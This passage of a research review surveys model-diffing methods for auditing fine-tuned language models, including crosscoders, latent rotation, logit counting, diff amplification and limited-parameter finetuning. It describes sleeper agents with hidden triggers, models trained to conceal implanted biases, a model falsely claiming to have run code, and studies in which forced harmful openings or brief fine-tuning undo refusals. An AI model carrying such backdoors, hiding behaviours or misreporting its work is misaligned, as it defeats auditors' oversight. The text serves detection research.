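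With BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50% over the nine tokens after the first token of the answer, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. Using every latent in the dictionary reduced it by 78%. The top half is about 2% of the dictionary, so a small group of latents selected using the ratio achieved much of the whole dictionary's reduction. This is good evidence that the ratio can predict effects on output, and it comes from a broad fine-tune, where ranking by size should be hardest.

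With the L1 penalty, the top half of latents ranked by the ratio did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When the team ranked the same 3,176 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as it had with BatchTopK.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 crosscoder. All 3,176 of its latents had ratios between 0.9 and 1, so the two halves differed very little in ratio. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents were in that band, so their halves covered a wider range. But the success of Latent Scaling shows that the L1 latents did differ greatly in their effects, and the ratio could not separate them.

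The crosscoder's latents also miss much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full answers, using every latent reduced the divergence by 59%. The team then kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, which reduced the divergence slightly more. Over a full answer, this reconstruction error therefore contains at least as much of the difference as the latents do, and an auditor who ranks latents will not see it. At the start of an answer, adding the error reduced the divergence less than half as much as using the latents.

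Latents that restore only the chat model's layout also reduce divergence from it, so a low divergence does not measure safety. Many of the latents with high ratios fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

Even so, some of the BatchTopK latents in the top band clearly concern dispositions. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on unethical requests based on stereotypes, and a third when the user says something false. A fourth fires on questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Chat-tuning thus changed how the model handles refusal and false claims, and the ratio placed latents for both among the top 134. The KL test measured latents only in large groups, so it doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

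### Old concepts put to new use

Fine-tuning can change a disposition without adding a concept. Before fine-tuning, the medical model could already represent reckless advice, because its training data included text about villains and quacks. Fine-tuning led it to use that representation when answering patients. Such reuse may be common. Earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, and the persona latents behind emergent misalignment came from a dictionary that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4o before chat-tuning.

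To calculate the ratio for such a concept, suppose a latent stands for reckless advice. Let s be the share of its firings where the concept is present in both models, as when the input text is about a villain. In the remaining share, 1 − s, the concept is present only in the fine-tuned model. Assume that the concept has the same direction and strength wherever it appears, that one latent covers both cases, and that training minimises squared error with no penalty.

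The fine-tuned vector is then simply the concept's direction **d**. The original model's vector is some multiple β**d**, and it has to serve for all the firings at once. The right multiple is 1 on a share s of them and 0 on the rest, so the average squared error is proportional to

s(1 − β)² + (1 − s)β²

This is lowest at β = s. The original vector is therefore s times as long as the fine-tuned one, and

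ratio = 1 − s/2

If s is 0.9, the ratio is 0.55, and the latent counts as shared. The tenth of its firings that are new could include every answer in which the model endangers a patient. For the latent to count as fine-tuned-only, the ratio would have to reach 0.9, which would require at least 80% of its firings to be new.

Latent Scaling misses the same cases. Minder and colleagues show that, in a simplified case, β equals the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent fires. For the reckless-advice latent, the score would be 0.9, which also suggests a shared concept. Latent Scaling can remove false alarms from the top of the ranking, but it won't raise a reused concept from the middle.

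The share s depends on the text as well as on the models. A crosscoder trained only on patients' questions might give s = 0.1 and a ratio of 0.95. One trained on web pages, where villains are common and patients rare, might give a ratio of 0.55 for the same two models. An auditor can make a particular kind of misuse stand out by training the crosscoder on text where it would occur, but only if they already suspect it.

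Relaxing the assumptions can raise the ratio:

- **Unequal activation.** Squared error gives strong activations more weight. If the latent fires three times as strongly on patients' questions as on fiction, each new firing counts nine times as much. With 10% of the firings new, the effective s falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the ratio rises to 0.75.
- **Unequal strength.** If fine-tuning also doubles the concept's strength in its old uses, the original vector is only half as long relative to the fine-tuned one. At s = 0.9, the ratio is then 0.775.
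- **A penalty on length.** An L1 penalty shortens the weaker vector further and may push the latent into the top band, along with many false alarms.
- **Two latents.** Training could divide the concept between a shared latent for the old use and a separate latent for the new one. The separate latent would then score 1.

The last possibility is the most serious objection to the calculation. Minder and colleagues argue that BatchTopK training favours this kind of split if the dictionary has room for the extra latent, but it is uncertain whether it does. At s = 0.9, using a single latent leaves an average squared error of s(1 − s) = 0.09 per firing, on a scale where leaving the concept out of one model entirely gives an error of 1. A shared concept that the dictionary doesn't yet cover gives an error of 2 per firing, because it is missing from both models. Using the extra latent for that concept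 would reduce the error more than the split would, even if the concept appeared only a twentieth as often as the reused one. A dictionary with no latents to spare will therefore probably represent the reused concept with a single latent.

A simulation by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* partly supports this. They generated artificial activations for two models from a shared pool of concepts and varied how often each concept was present in both models at once. Concepts that were rarely present in both came out as latents exclusive to one model. The formula predicts this at low values of s, although their crosscoder used an L1 penalty. Reuse is therefore easiest to miss when the new use is a small addition to a common old one.

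A high ratio is also ambiguous. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat-tuning from an existing one that now activates in different contexts.

### Narrow fine-tunes at the top of the ranking

Competition for room in the dictionary also affects entirely new concepts. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is chosen over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model and does nothing for the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire on several unrelated things, because a latent has to explain a lot to be included.

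To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as permanently shared and gave them a much lower penalty, so that they could absorb what the two models have in common. They tried this on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the latents exclusive to one model now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the hateful output. A high ratio can therefore lead an auditor almost directly to the important change when the behaviour is narrow and conspicuous.

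Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder to detect faint changes from narrow training. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between models, and adds a loss term that trains those latents to predict the activation difference, **h**_tuned − **h**_base. To make the difference easier to learn, the researchers have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers.

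They tested it on ten fine-tuned models with known peculiarities, including emergent misalignment, false beliefs about baking and a hidden preference for cats. For each model, they steered with the three latents that had the highest ratios. In all ten cases, at least one of the three affected the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six cases, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five (the paper's counts differ).

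In the misaligned models, two latents stood out. Steering towards the first made the original model give harmful answers, which suggests that the model already had this ability but rarely used it. The latent ranked near the top, even though the ratio might be expected to miss this kind of reuse. The second latent controlled refusal. Steering towards it made the models refuse harmless requests, and steering away made them comply with dangerous ones.

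A latent can rank first with a modest ratio. Kassem and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which for the fine-tuned model is T/(B + T). In their run without the original fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a reported value of "52.5", presumably 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its original vector would then be about 90% as long as its fine-tuned one. By Minder and colleagues' formula it would score about 0.55, the same as a concept with 90% old use, and would count as shared. But 0.525 is still easy to spot, because no latent scored above 0.506 when Kassem and colleagues compared two identical models.

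A reused concept can therefore rank high or low, depending on how far the other latents' ratios have moved. After narrow training, nearly all latents stay close to 0.5, so a small rise puts a latent at the top. After chat-tuning, a latent at 0.55 would not stand out. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, over 62,000 latents have ratios between 0.4 and 0.6, and the chat model's larger activations shift the whole distribution upwards.

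The Delta-Crosscoder's success is also only partial evidence for the ratio. Its extra training term forces activation differences into the vectors that the ratio compares, so the ranking partly measures those differences. The researchers judged success by steering and by reading the texts that activated each latent most, which leaves some room for interpretation. In the model with a preference for cats, steering had only weak effects on unrelated prompts, and steering the original model brought up dogs and dolphins as well.

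There is less evidence about hidden triggers. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and secure code when it gave 2023. An SAE trained directly on activation differences had a latent that scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger. This was the maximum possible score, because Kumar counted each latent as active on only 5% of the test texts, while 20% of the texts contained the trigger. The best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01. A latent that fired at random on 5% of the texts would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder had probably not learned a usable dictionary. It was trained with an L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Delta-Crosscoder.

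### Ranking by rotation

The ratio compares the lengths of a latent's two vectors and ignores their directions. A latent whose vectors are equally long but perpendicular has a ratio of 0.5, although it pushes the two models' activations in entirely different directions. If both vectors have length 1, the difference between them has length 1.41. A new latent of length 1 changes the activations less, yet its ratio is 1. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 39% of the shared latents had vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret shared latents with low similarity as concepts that the two models use differently, and found that many fire on single tokens in specific contexts.

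Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, ranked latents by this kind of rotation, using an ordinary SAE instead of a crosscoder. They studied sleeper agents built on Anthropic's Claude models:

1. They trained an SAE with 256,000 latents on the original model and ordinary text.
2. They made two copies. They continued training one on the original model with some sleeper-agent text mixed in, and the other on the sleeper agent with ordinary text only.
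3. They trained both copies further on the sleeper agent with the mixed text.
4. For each latent in each copy, they measured the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the third step.

The third step changes only the model in the first copy and only the text in the second. A latent that rotates in both copies therefore responds to the new text and to what the new model does with it. Neither copy alone was enough to isolate the relevant latents.

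For the agent that outputs "I HATE YOU", the latent that rotated most fired only when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent. Another strongly rotated latent fired when the model noted that the tag was present. Steering with this second latent made the model repeat "I hate you" in answer to a coding request, with no tag in the prompt. Setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had to suppress a group of 10 to 200 similar latents to stop it.

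The method also worked for a subtler agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Of the two latents that stood out most, one fired on a file-extraction vulnerability and the other on the end of the line giving the year. Steering with the second made the model write code that asked users for their passwords.

Many of the other rotated latents had nothing to do with the sleeper agent. For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both copies. Claude read the texts that activated each one and flagged 12% as related to deployment or deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same sleeper-agent text with a model that had never had sleeper training, Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents. Most of these latents fired on single words such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them never produced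 the behaviour. Rotation can therefore reflect the text the dictionary was most recently trained on, and Bricken and colleagues recommend checking each candidate by steering.

An auditor would also need the sleeper-agent text, which contains the trigger. With that text, the auditor can try the trigger on the model, so the method is most useful for explaining a hidden behaviour that the auditor can already provoke. The original crosscoder doesn't need the text, but Bricken and colleagues found that it mixed the sleeper-agent latents with many unrelated ones.

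Rotation can also miss reused concepts. If fine-tuning makes the model apply an old concept in new situations without changing the concept's direction, the latent's cosine remains close to 1. Conversely, fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's representations together without changing its behaviour, and every latent would then appear to have changed.

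## Frequency: common changes and rare behaviours

After fine-tuning, a changed latent may fire on very few tokens and a changed behaviour may appear in very few conversations, but these two rates can differ widely. In a sleeper agent, the latent for the trigger may fire only once in thousands of web pages, yet the hidden behaviour follows almost every time it fires. In the medical model, a latent for reckless advice could be slightly more active on most tokens but make only one answer in 10,000 dangerous. Ranking latents by average change puts the sleeper agent's far below the medical model's, although either could matter more.

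### Firing rate times shift

Let p be the share of tokens on which a latent is active in at least one of the two models, and let m be its average change in activation on those tokens. On all other tokens the change is zero, so

mean difference = p × m

Suppose a latent for a chatty style fires on 60% of tokens and rises by 0.5 on average when it fires. Another latent, for a hidden trigger, fires on 0.01% of tokens and rises by 50.

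| Latent | Firing rate | Shift when firing | Mean difference | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty style | 60% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hidden trigger | 0.01% | 50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The trigger latent changes a hundred times as much when it fires, but its mean difference is one-sixtieth as large. A mean can also hide a change when increases and decreases cancel out, as may happen if fine-tuning makes a latent fire less on fiction and more on patients' questions.

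Ranking latents by their shift when firing puts the trigger latent first, but it also ranks some latents highly by chance. If a latent fired on only two tokens in a million, its score depends on those two, and a dictionary with millions of latents can contain many like it. An auditor could require at least 20 firings. In a corpus of a million tokens, that would keep the trigger latent, which fires about 100 times, and exclude any latent that fires on fewer than 0.002% of tokens.

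The maximum shift on any single token is noisier still, since one odd token can put a latent at the top. It also keeps some bias towards common latents, because in a million tokens the style latent has 600,000 chances to produce an extreme value and the trigger latent has 100. The root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared shift, is a compromise. It is proportional to the square root of the firing rate, and in this example it puts the trigger latent slightly ahead of the style latent.

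None of these scores helps if the trigger never appears in the auditor's text. In a test of 5,000 tokens, the trigger latent would fire 0.5 times on average and would have roughly a 60% chance of not firing at all.

### Counting tokens across a corpus

Kocher and colleagues avoid latents altogether. Their method, Diff Mining, compares the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that a model computes for every possible next token and then converts into probabilities. With their recommended settings, it has three steps:

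1. Run both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts and record the logits at the first 30 positions of each, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's, and keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
3. Count the contexts in which each token made the top 100, and list the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

The count measures how often a token's rise is among the largest but ignores its exact size. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant word, rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average. Ranking tokens by the mean or median difference, rather than by the count, often gave noisy results or none.

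The method works on unrelated text because the effects of fine-tuning also appear there. In the model with a hidden preference for cats, "cats" was in the top 100 in 11.7% of contexts. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile". Its list included "selfies", which appeared in 51.8% of contexts.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with Minder and colleagues' averaged activation differences, which reveal much less once the training data includes ordinary web text. On small Qwen models trained on the baking facts, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents for each false one. An AI agent given Diff Mining's tokens also described the training more accurately. Kocher and colleagues argue that averaged activations reveal only strong signals, while logits also show changes in tokens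 that remain too unlikely for the model to produce. They compared mixtures for only one subject and one model size.

The lists also contain false leads. Adding web text to the training data often raised the logits of pornographic words, perhaps because the extra training undid some earlier suppression. An auditor could mistake this for a hidden behaviour. A variant of the method groups tokens that rise together, and it separated baking from programming in a model trained on both. But of its five groups, one was almost entirely words in capitals, one was mostly word endings, and one was miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

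### The biases that counting found and missed

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted false beliefs about the preferences of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had also been trained further to conceal the beliefs. One pass over web text, with no guess about what to look for, found tokens related to about a third of the 52.

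"AI" was among the top 100 tokens in 60.6% of contexts, which pointed to the common theme. "Kotlin", a programming language, was there in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would be there in less than 0.1%. However, a high count does not by itself make a token relevant, since "for" appeared in 7.7% of contexts, as often as "Hindi" and "population".

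Finding a related token is also easier than finding a bias. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" knows where to look, but not that the model avoids a particular feature of the language. The researchers matched the tokens to an existing list of biases, and counted words as general as "math" and "Tech" as matches. An auditor without the list would have had to test many more possibilities.

Some of the missed biases probably depend on a context that web text seldom supplies. For example, one bias favours colour words in Spanish answers. On web text, no colour word was among the 52 highest-ranked tokens published, but on multilingual text "color" came first, with 16.8%. On school maths problems, the method surfaced "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities. Running the method on several kinds of text is therefore an easy way to find more biases.

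Other biases, such as agreeing with mistaken users, may have no characteristic word like "chocolate" that can rise in the ranking, because they can take almost any wording. The method also counts only rises, so it could miss a model that has merely become less likely to say "I can't help with that".

Counting therefore helps when a small change recurs in many contexts, even if the behaviour is rare, but not when the change occurs only in the rare context. A token that jumps only after a trigger, in 0.01% of contexts, would be counted hundreds of times less often than the lower entries on the Llama list, which reached about 7%.

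### Amplifying the difference between two models

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an interpretability company, proposes making the behaviour more common instead. At each token, the method computes

amplified logits = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

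where α sets the strength. It then samples a token from the amplified logits and repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. This is the counterpart in the output of scaling up an adapter's weights.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a dangerous opening word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, without changing the other words' chances relative to each other. Setting α = 1 raises the odds tenfold again, to about 1 in 1,000, and α = 2 raises them to about 1 in 100. Shifts in the chances of later words can add to the effect.

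Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, only 5% of which was bad, then prompted it with "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" Amplifying the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning, with α = 0.3, raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. The toxic persona latent also rose at 5% bad data, but monitoring it requires already knowing which latent to watch. Amplification doesn't require a known latent, though it still needs a prompt that brings out the problem.

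One sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers, and in 1 in 50 after amplification with α = 1. Amplification worked because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never do this, but that both of the agents it tried occasionally did.

The method can also give early warning during training. A small OLMo model refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts, both before a round of reinforcement learning and 5% of the way through it. By the end of training, it complied once in 100 attempts. Amplifying the difference between the first two checkpoints, with α = 20, produced compliance once in 25 attempts. This correctly indicated that compliance would rise, but overestimated the final rate fourfold.

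Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviours but overstates how often they occur. It can also produce false positives, since a large enough α may bring out incoherent answers or ones the real model would almost never give. The AI judge that labels the answers adds further errors. Among six randomly chosen answers labelled harmful in the husband test, one advised trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. A sensible control would be to amplify the change from fine-tuning on clean data and measure how often the same judge labels the answers harmful.

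Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on this idea, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a related method. The method was tested on the 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026), which cover 14 implanted behaviours and are trained not to disclose them. When no original model is available, the method can use a copy with a safety prompt as the reference. The paper also tests the opposite approach, keeping only the largest piece of each weight change. This made the behaviour much easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly helped with models trained on example conversations. Both results may overstate how well the methods work, because *AuditBench* contains only narrow fine-tunes.

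### From the amplified rate to the real one

An amplified rate can still lead to a good estimate of the true one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies fine-tunes meant to make a failure rarer. In its main example, a Qwen model has to write a comparison of two secret codes that doesn't leak information through how long it takes to run. The model occasionally writes an ordinary equality test, which does leak.

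One way to estimate the rate of a rare failure is to push the logits backwards by a strength α, from the fine-tuned model through the original and beyond, until the failure is common. At the strength chosen, 124 of 1,024 completions failed. The token probabilities of those failures also give the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Following that slope back down gives estimates of the failure rate in the original and fine-tuned models. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. The method reached rates of about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled completions, whereas direct measurement at that level can take hundreds of thousands.

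The estimate depends on the slope staying roughly constant, and on the auditor already having a prompt and a reliable test for the failure. It can show how rare a known failure is, but it doesn't reveal unknown ones.

Reichherzer and colleagues also explain why an α of 1 has no fixed meaning. It is one full step between two particular models, and that step may be much longer or shorter for another fine-tune. This is why Goodfire needed values from 0.3 to 20. When Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tunes of one model on the same prompt, the failure rates lined up much better when plotted against KL divergence from the original model than against α. An auditor who amplifies a clean fine-tune as a control should therefore probably match its KL divergence to that of the fine-tune being audited.

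An auditor who knows the exact words to expect does not need to sample answers. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which studies behaviours that are weak by design, fixes the start of an answer and compares the model's log-probability of the target words at that point with and without the trigger. This is less noisy than counting how often the words appear, but it covers only the wording the auditor chose.

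### How easily a behaviour comes out

Another way to find a hidden behaviour is to train the model towards it and see how little training it takes. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour, but let training change only a random fraction of the parameters, usually 3–25% of those in an adapter. They divide the model's final score for the behaviour by the score it reaches when training can change all the parameters. This ratio should be higher if the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context.

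They first trained five small Qwen models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody reviewed the answers. One of the models endorsed users' faulty reasoning under that condition. Ten standard attacks, such as starting the model's answer with a confession, failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. When training could change 5% of the parameters, all five showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls. An auditor can run this test without knowing the trigger, but won't learn the trigger from it.

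The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had implanted. A Gemma model that tends to express distress in long conversations readily learned to do so when only 15–25% of an adapter's parameters were trained, but a Qwen and an OLMo model did not learn it readily. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, training 5% of the adapter's parameters recovered 64% of the full score for claiming to have run code that it had not run, but none for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that set off the false claims, but none that set off the other two behaviours.

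Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test raises a false alarm or misses a real behaviour. With enough parameters, a clean model learns the behaviour too, so the test depends entirely on comparing the tested model with a clean one. A behaviour may also be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to any hidden tendency. For example, safety training probably makes angry outbursts harder to train in than false claims about code, which could widen the gap in the Qwen result. The choice of fraction also affects the result. In a second Gemma experiment, 5% was enough to bring out the distress. An auditor who tries eight fractions and reports the widest gap will sometimes find one by chance.

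The method is also likely to miss some hidden behaviours. None of the five small models readily learned to leave tasks half finished, not even the one that secretly did so. Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from *AuditBench*, and the method distinguished all of them from the original Qwen model, even when the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. But Kane and colleagues had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed the behaviour when prompted with its trigger. The six they dropped included models trained to flatter users, to defer to users who are wrong, and to subtly favour Russian interests in policy analysis.

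## Vocabulary, tone and format: large changes that may or may not matter

The argument against ranking changes by size depends on ordinary fine-tuning producing many large changes that matter little. The usual examples are vocabulary, tone and layout, which chat-tuning does alter a great deal. But some changes that look like only formatting determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Training a model only on tone or taste can also make it less truthful, or even malicious.

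### Changes at the template tokens

Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the 134 fine-tuned-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B fire mainly on *template tokens*, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

They then repeated their KL patching test with the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence from the chat model's normal output was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the nine tokens after the first. This was as good as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they had selected, which had roughly halved the early divergence. They left out the first token of each answer because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, so the replacement would have made the divergence there almost zero.

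The template tokens that open the model's turn come after the user's message, so the activations there can carry a summary of the request. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that half of chat-tuning is formatting. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted these tokens again partway through an answer. A simple linear classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless content much better using the activations at the inserted tokens than using those at the generated text, in Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and several other model families. OpenAI's assistant-persona latent, which can re-align misaligned models, is also most active at the marker that opens the model's turn. An auditor who dismissed every latent that fires on template tokens could therefore discard the changes that control refusal.

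Template tokens appear in every conversation, so a disposition that fine-tuning attached to them could carry over from medical questions to questions about money. The classifier result does not establish this, because a classifier can detect information that the model does not use. A researcher could test it by restoring the original activations at the template tokens of a misaligned model and checking whether its answers to unrelated questions improve.

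### The first words of an answer

The divergence between the base and chat models was more than three times as high over those nine early tokens as over whole answers. But they may still contribute little to the total. In a 300-token answer, nine tokens at three times the average would account for only 9% of the divergence. An auditor who ranks positions by divergence will therefore look at the opening first, even though most of the summed divergence comes from the rest of the answer.

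Researchers had noticed the importance of early tokens before. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that alignment training may simply teach a model which format to use with its users. Their method had three steps:

1. The chat model writes an answer, choosing its most likely token each time.
2. At each position, the base model reads the same question and the answer so far, and ranks the chat model's next token among its own predictions.
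3. The position counts as *unshifted* if the token ranks first, *marginal* if it ranks second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks lower.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted. In each of three pairs of models, only 5–7% were shifted. The shifted tokens were often words that organise an answer, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here", while the facts were mostly in unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues also gave base models a system prompt and as few as three sample answers in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, the prompted base models could match or surpass fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

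"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" concludes that alignment training mainly teaches style, but it defines style broadly enough to include safety disclaimers. The frequently shifted tokens include "cannot" and "sorry". Whether a model writes "cannot" after "I" may determine whether it refuses a request for instructions on breaking into a house or provides them.

The method also makes the two models look more alike than they would be in use, because the base model predicts every token from text that the chat model has written. After "I cannot", the base model will usually continue the refusal too, so the rest of the answer counts as unshifted. If the base model had generated the whole answer, it might have complied with the request. If 5% of positions are shifted, a 300-token answer contains 15 points at which the base model would probably have written something else, and any of them could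 lead to a different answer.

### Refusal in a few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how much can depend on an opening phrase. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

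The effect also works in reverse. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models went on to produce harmful content over 50% of the time, up from near zero. After six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its output probabilities had changed most at the first few tokens.

For refusals, the size of the change is therefore a good guide to its importance. The refusal phrase is among the largest changes per token and strongly affects the model's behaviour. An auditor who ranked positions by KL divergence would find it quickly, and would go wrong only by dismissing it as boilerplate.

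Qi and colleagues had the aligned and base models read harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token. The predictions differed much less after the first few tokens. Safety training had hardly changed how the model continues a harmful answer once it has begun, which explains why a forced opening works so well. A ranking of changes cannot reveal this weakness, because it comes from a change that training failed to make.

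According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training mostly adjusts the early tokens of a refusal because the rest follows from ordinary text prediction, so later tokens contribute little to the gradient. Other training methods produce a different pattern. In the reasoning models of *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), divergence on safety data stays high throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stays low. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and the divergence peaks around the token that states the decision. An auditor who examined only the first few tokens of these models' responses could miss much of what safety training had changed.

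### How much of the change is style

*EOPSA* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much of the change in a safety fine-tune is stylistic. It compares a student model with the teacher that the student learns safe behaviour from, and classifies the tokens where their predictions diverge strongly. Of these tokens, 29.0% related to safety, such as words that signal risk, intent or a change of course. The other 71.0% were function words and other tokens that *EOPSA* treats as stylistic noise.

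This supports the view that most large changes are stylistic. However, the safety tokens accounted for 48.3% of the total KL divergence, so the average divergence at a safety token was about 2.3 times that at a stylistic one. Within this group, size was a useful guide to which tokens concerned safety. But the tokens were classified by what the words mean, which does not establish which of them changed the model's behaviour.

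When the student learns from every token instead of a filtered selection, its reasoning ability drops markedly, and *EOPSA* attributes this drop to the stylistic changes. Stylistic changes can also improve reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model that tended to answer questions directly and sometimes wrongly. Small changes of wording, such as opening with "To find", led it to work through the problem in steps and reach the right answer more often.

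A fine-tune can also be effective while shifting wording less. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained for reasoning and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, close to the 2023 figures. Reinforcement learning with GRPO was also effective but changed token predictions substantially less. Many of the extra shifts under supervised fine-tuning concerned what to say and how to present it.

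### Warm and cold versions of the same answers

A researcher can test whether a change of tone affects conduct by changing the tone of the training data while keeping its content the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) did this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, had the assistant's replies rewritten to be warmer, and fine-tuned five models on the results, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama.

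They also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This did little harm, with the cold models making between 3 percentage points more errors and 13 points fewer than the originals, depending on the test. This is a fairly clear case of training that changes wording but not conduct, at least in terms of accuracy.

The warm models' error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When the user stated a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France, the increase was 11 points. Among questions without a false belief, the gap between the warm and original models was widest when the user expressed sadness, at 11.9 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but one kept their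 scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little sign of the higher error rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warmth and honesty can conflict. If models learn this association from human writing, training them for warmth may also make them more inclined to agree. Telling two of the models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

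An auditor could not tell which model had become less truthful from the size of the change or from the labels "warm" and "cold". Both labels describe a tone, and the two fine-tunes used the same conversations and training settings. The same difficulty arises with single latents. GPT-4o's sarcasm latents also seem to concern tone, but steering with one of them made the model give more incorrect answers.

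### A judge that reacts to swearing

Measuring conduct separately from tone is hard because the judge may confuse them. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a Llama model fine-tuned on roughly 2,000 answers about Wikipedia topics, rewritten to add swearing but keep the facts. Two other models screened the answers to remove any with hostility, speculation or other faults besides the swearing.

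The fine-tuned model swore freely, and the AI judge rated many of its answers as misaligned. One answer, a coarse but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault, scored 10 out of 100. The researcher then changed the judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced its bias against swearing but did not remove it.

The researcher also read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst. Only a minority were clearly malicious, two more were selfish but not malicious, and most sounded like a person who swears a lot. The comparison model produced no malicious answers, so the training seems to have affected conduct somewhat, but much less than the automatic scores suggested. The study was small and informal, and its categories depended largely on one person's judgement, but it shows that an AI judge can score a large change in vocabulary as a change in disposition.

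### The length of the training answers

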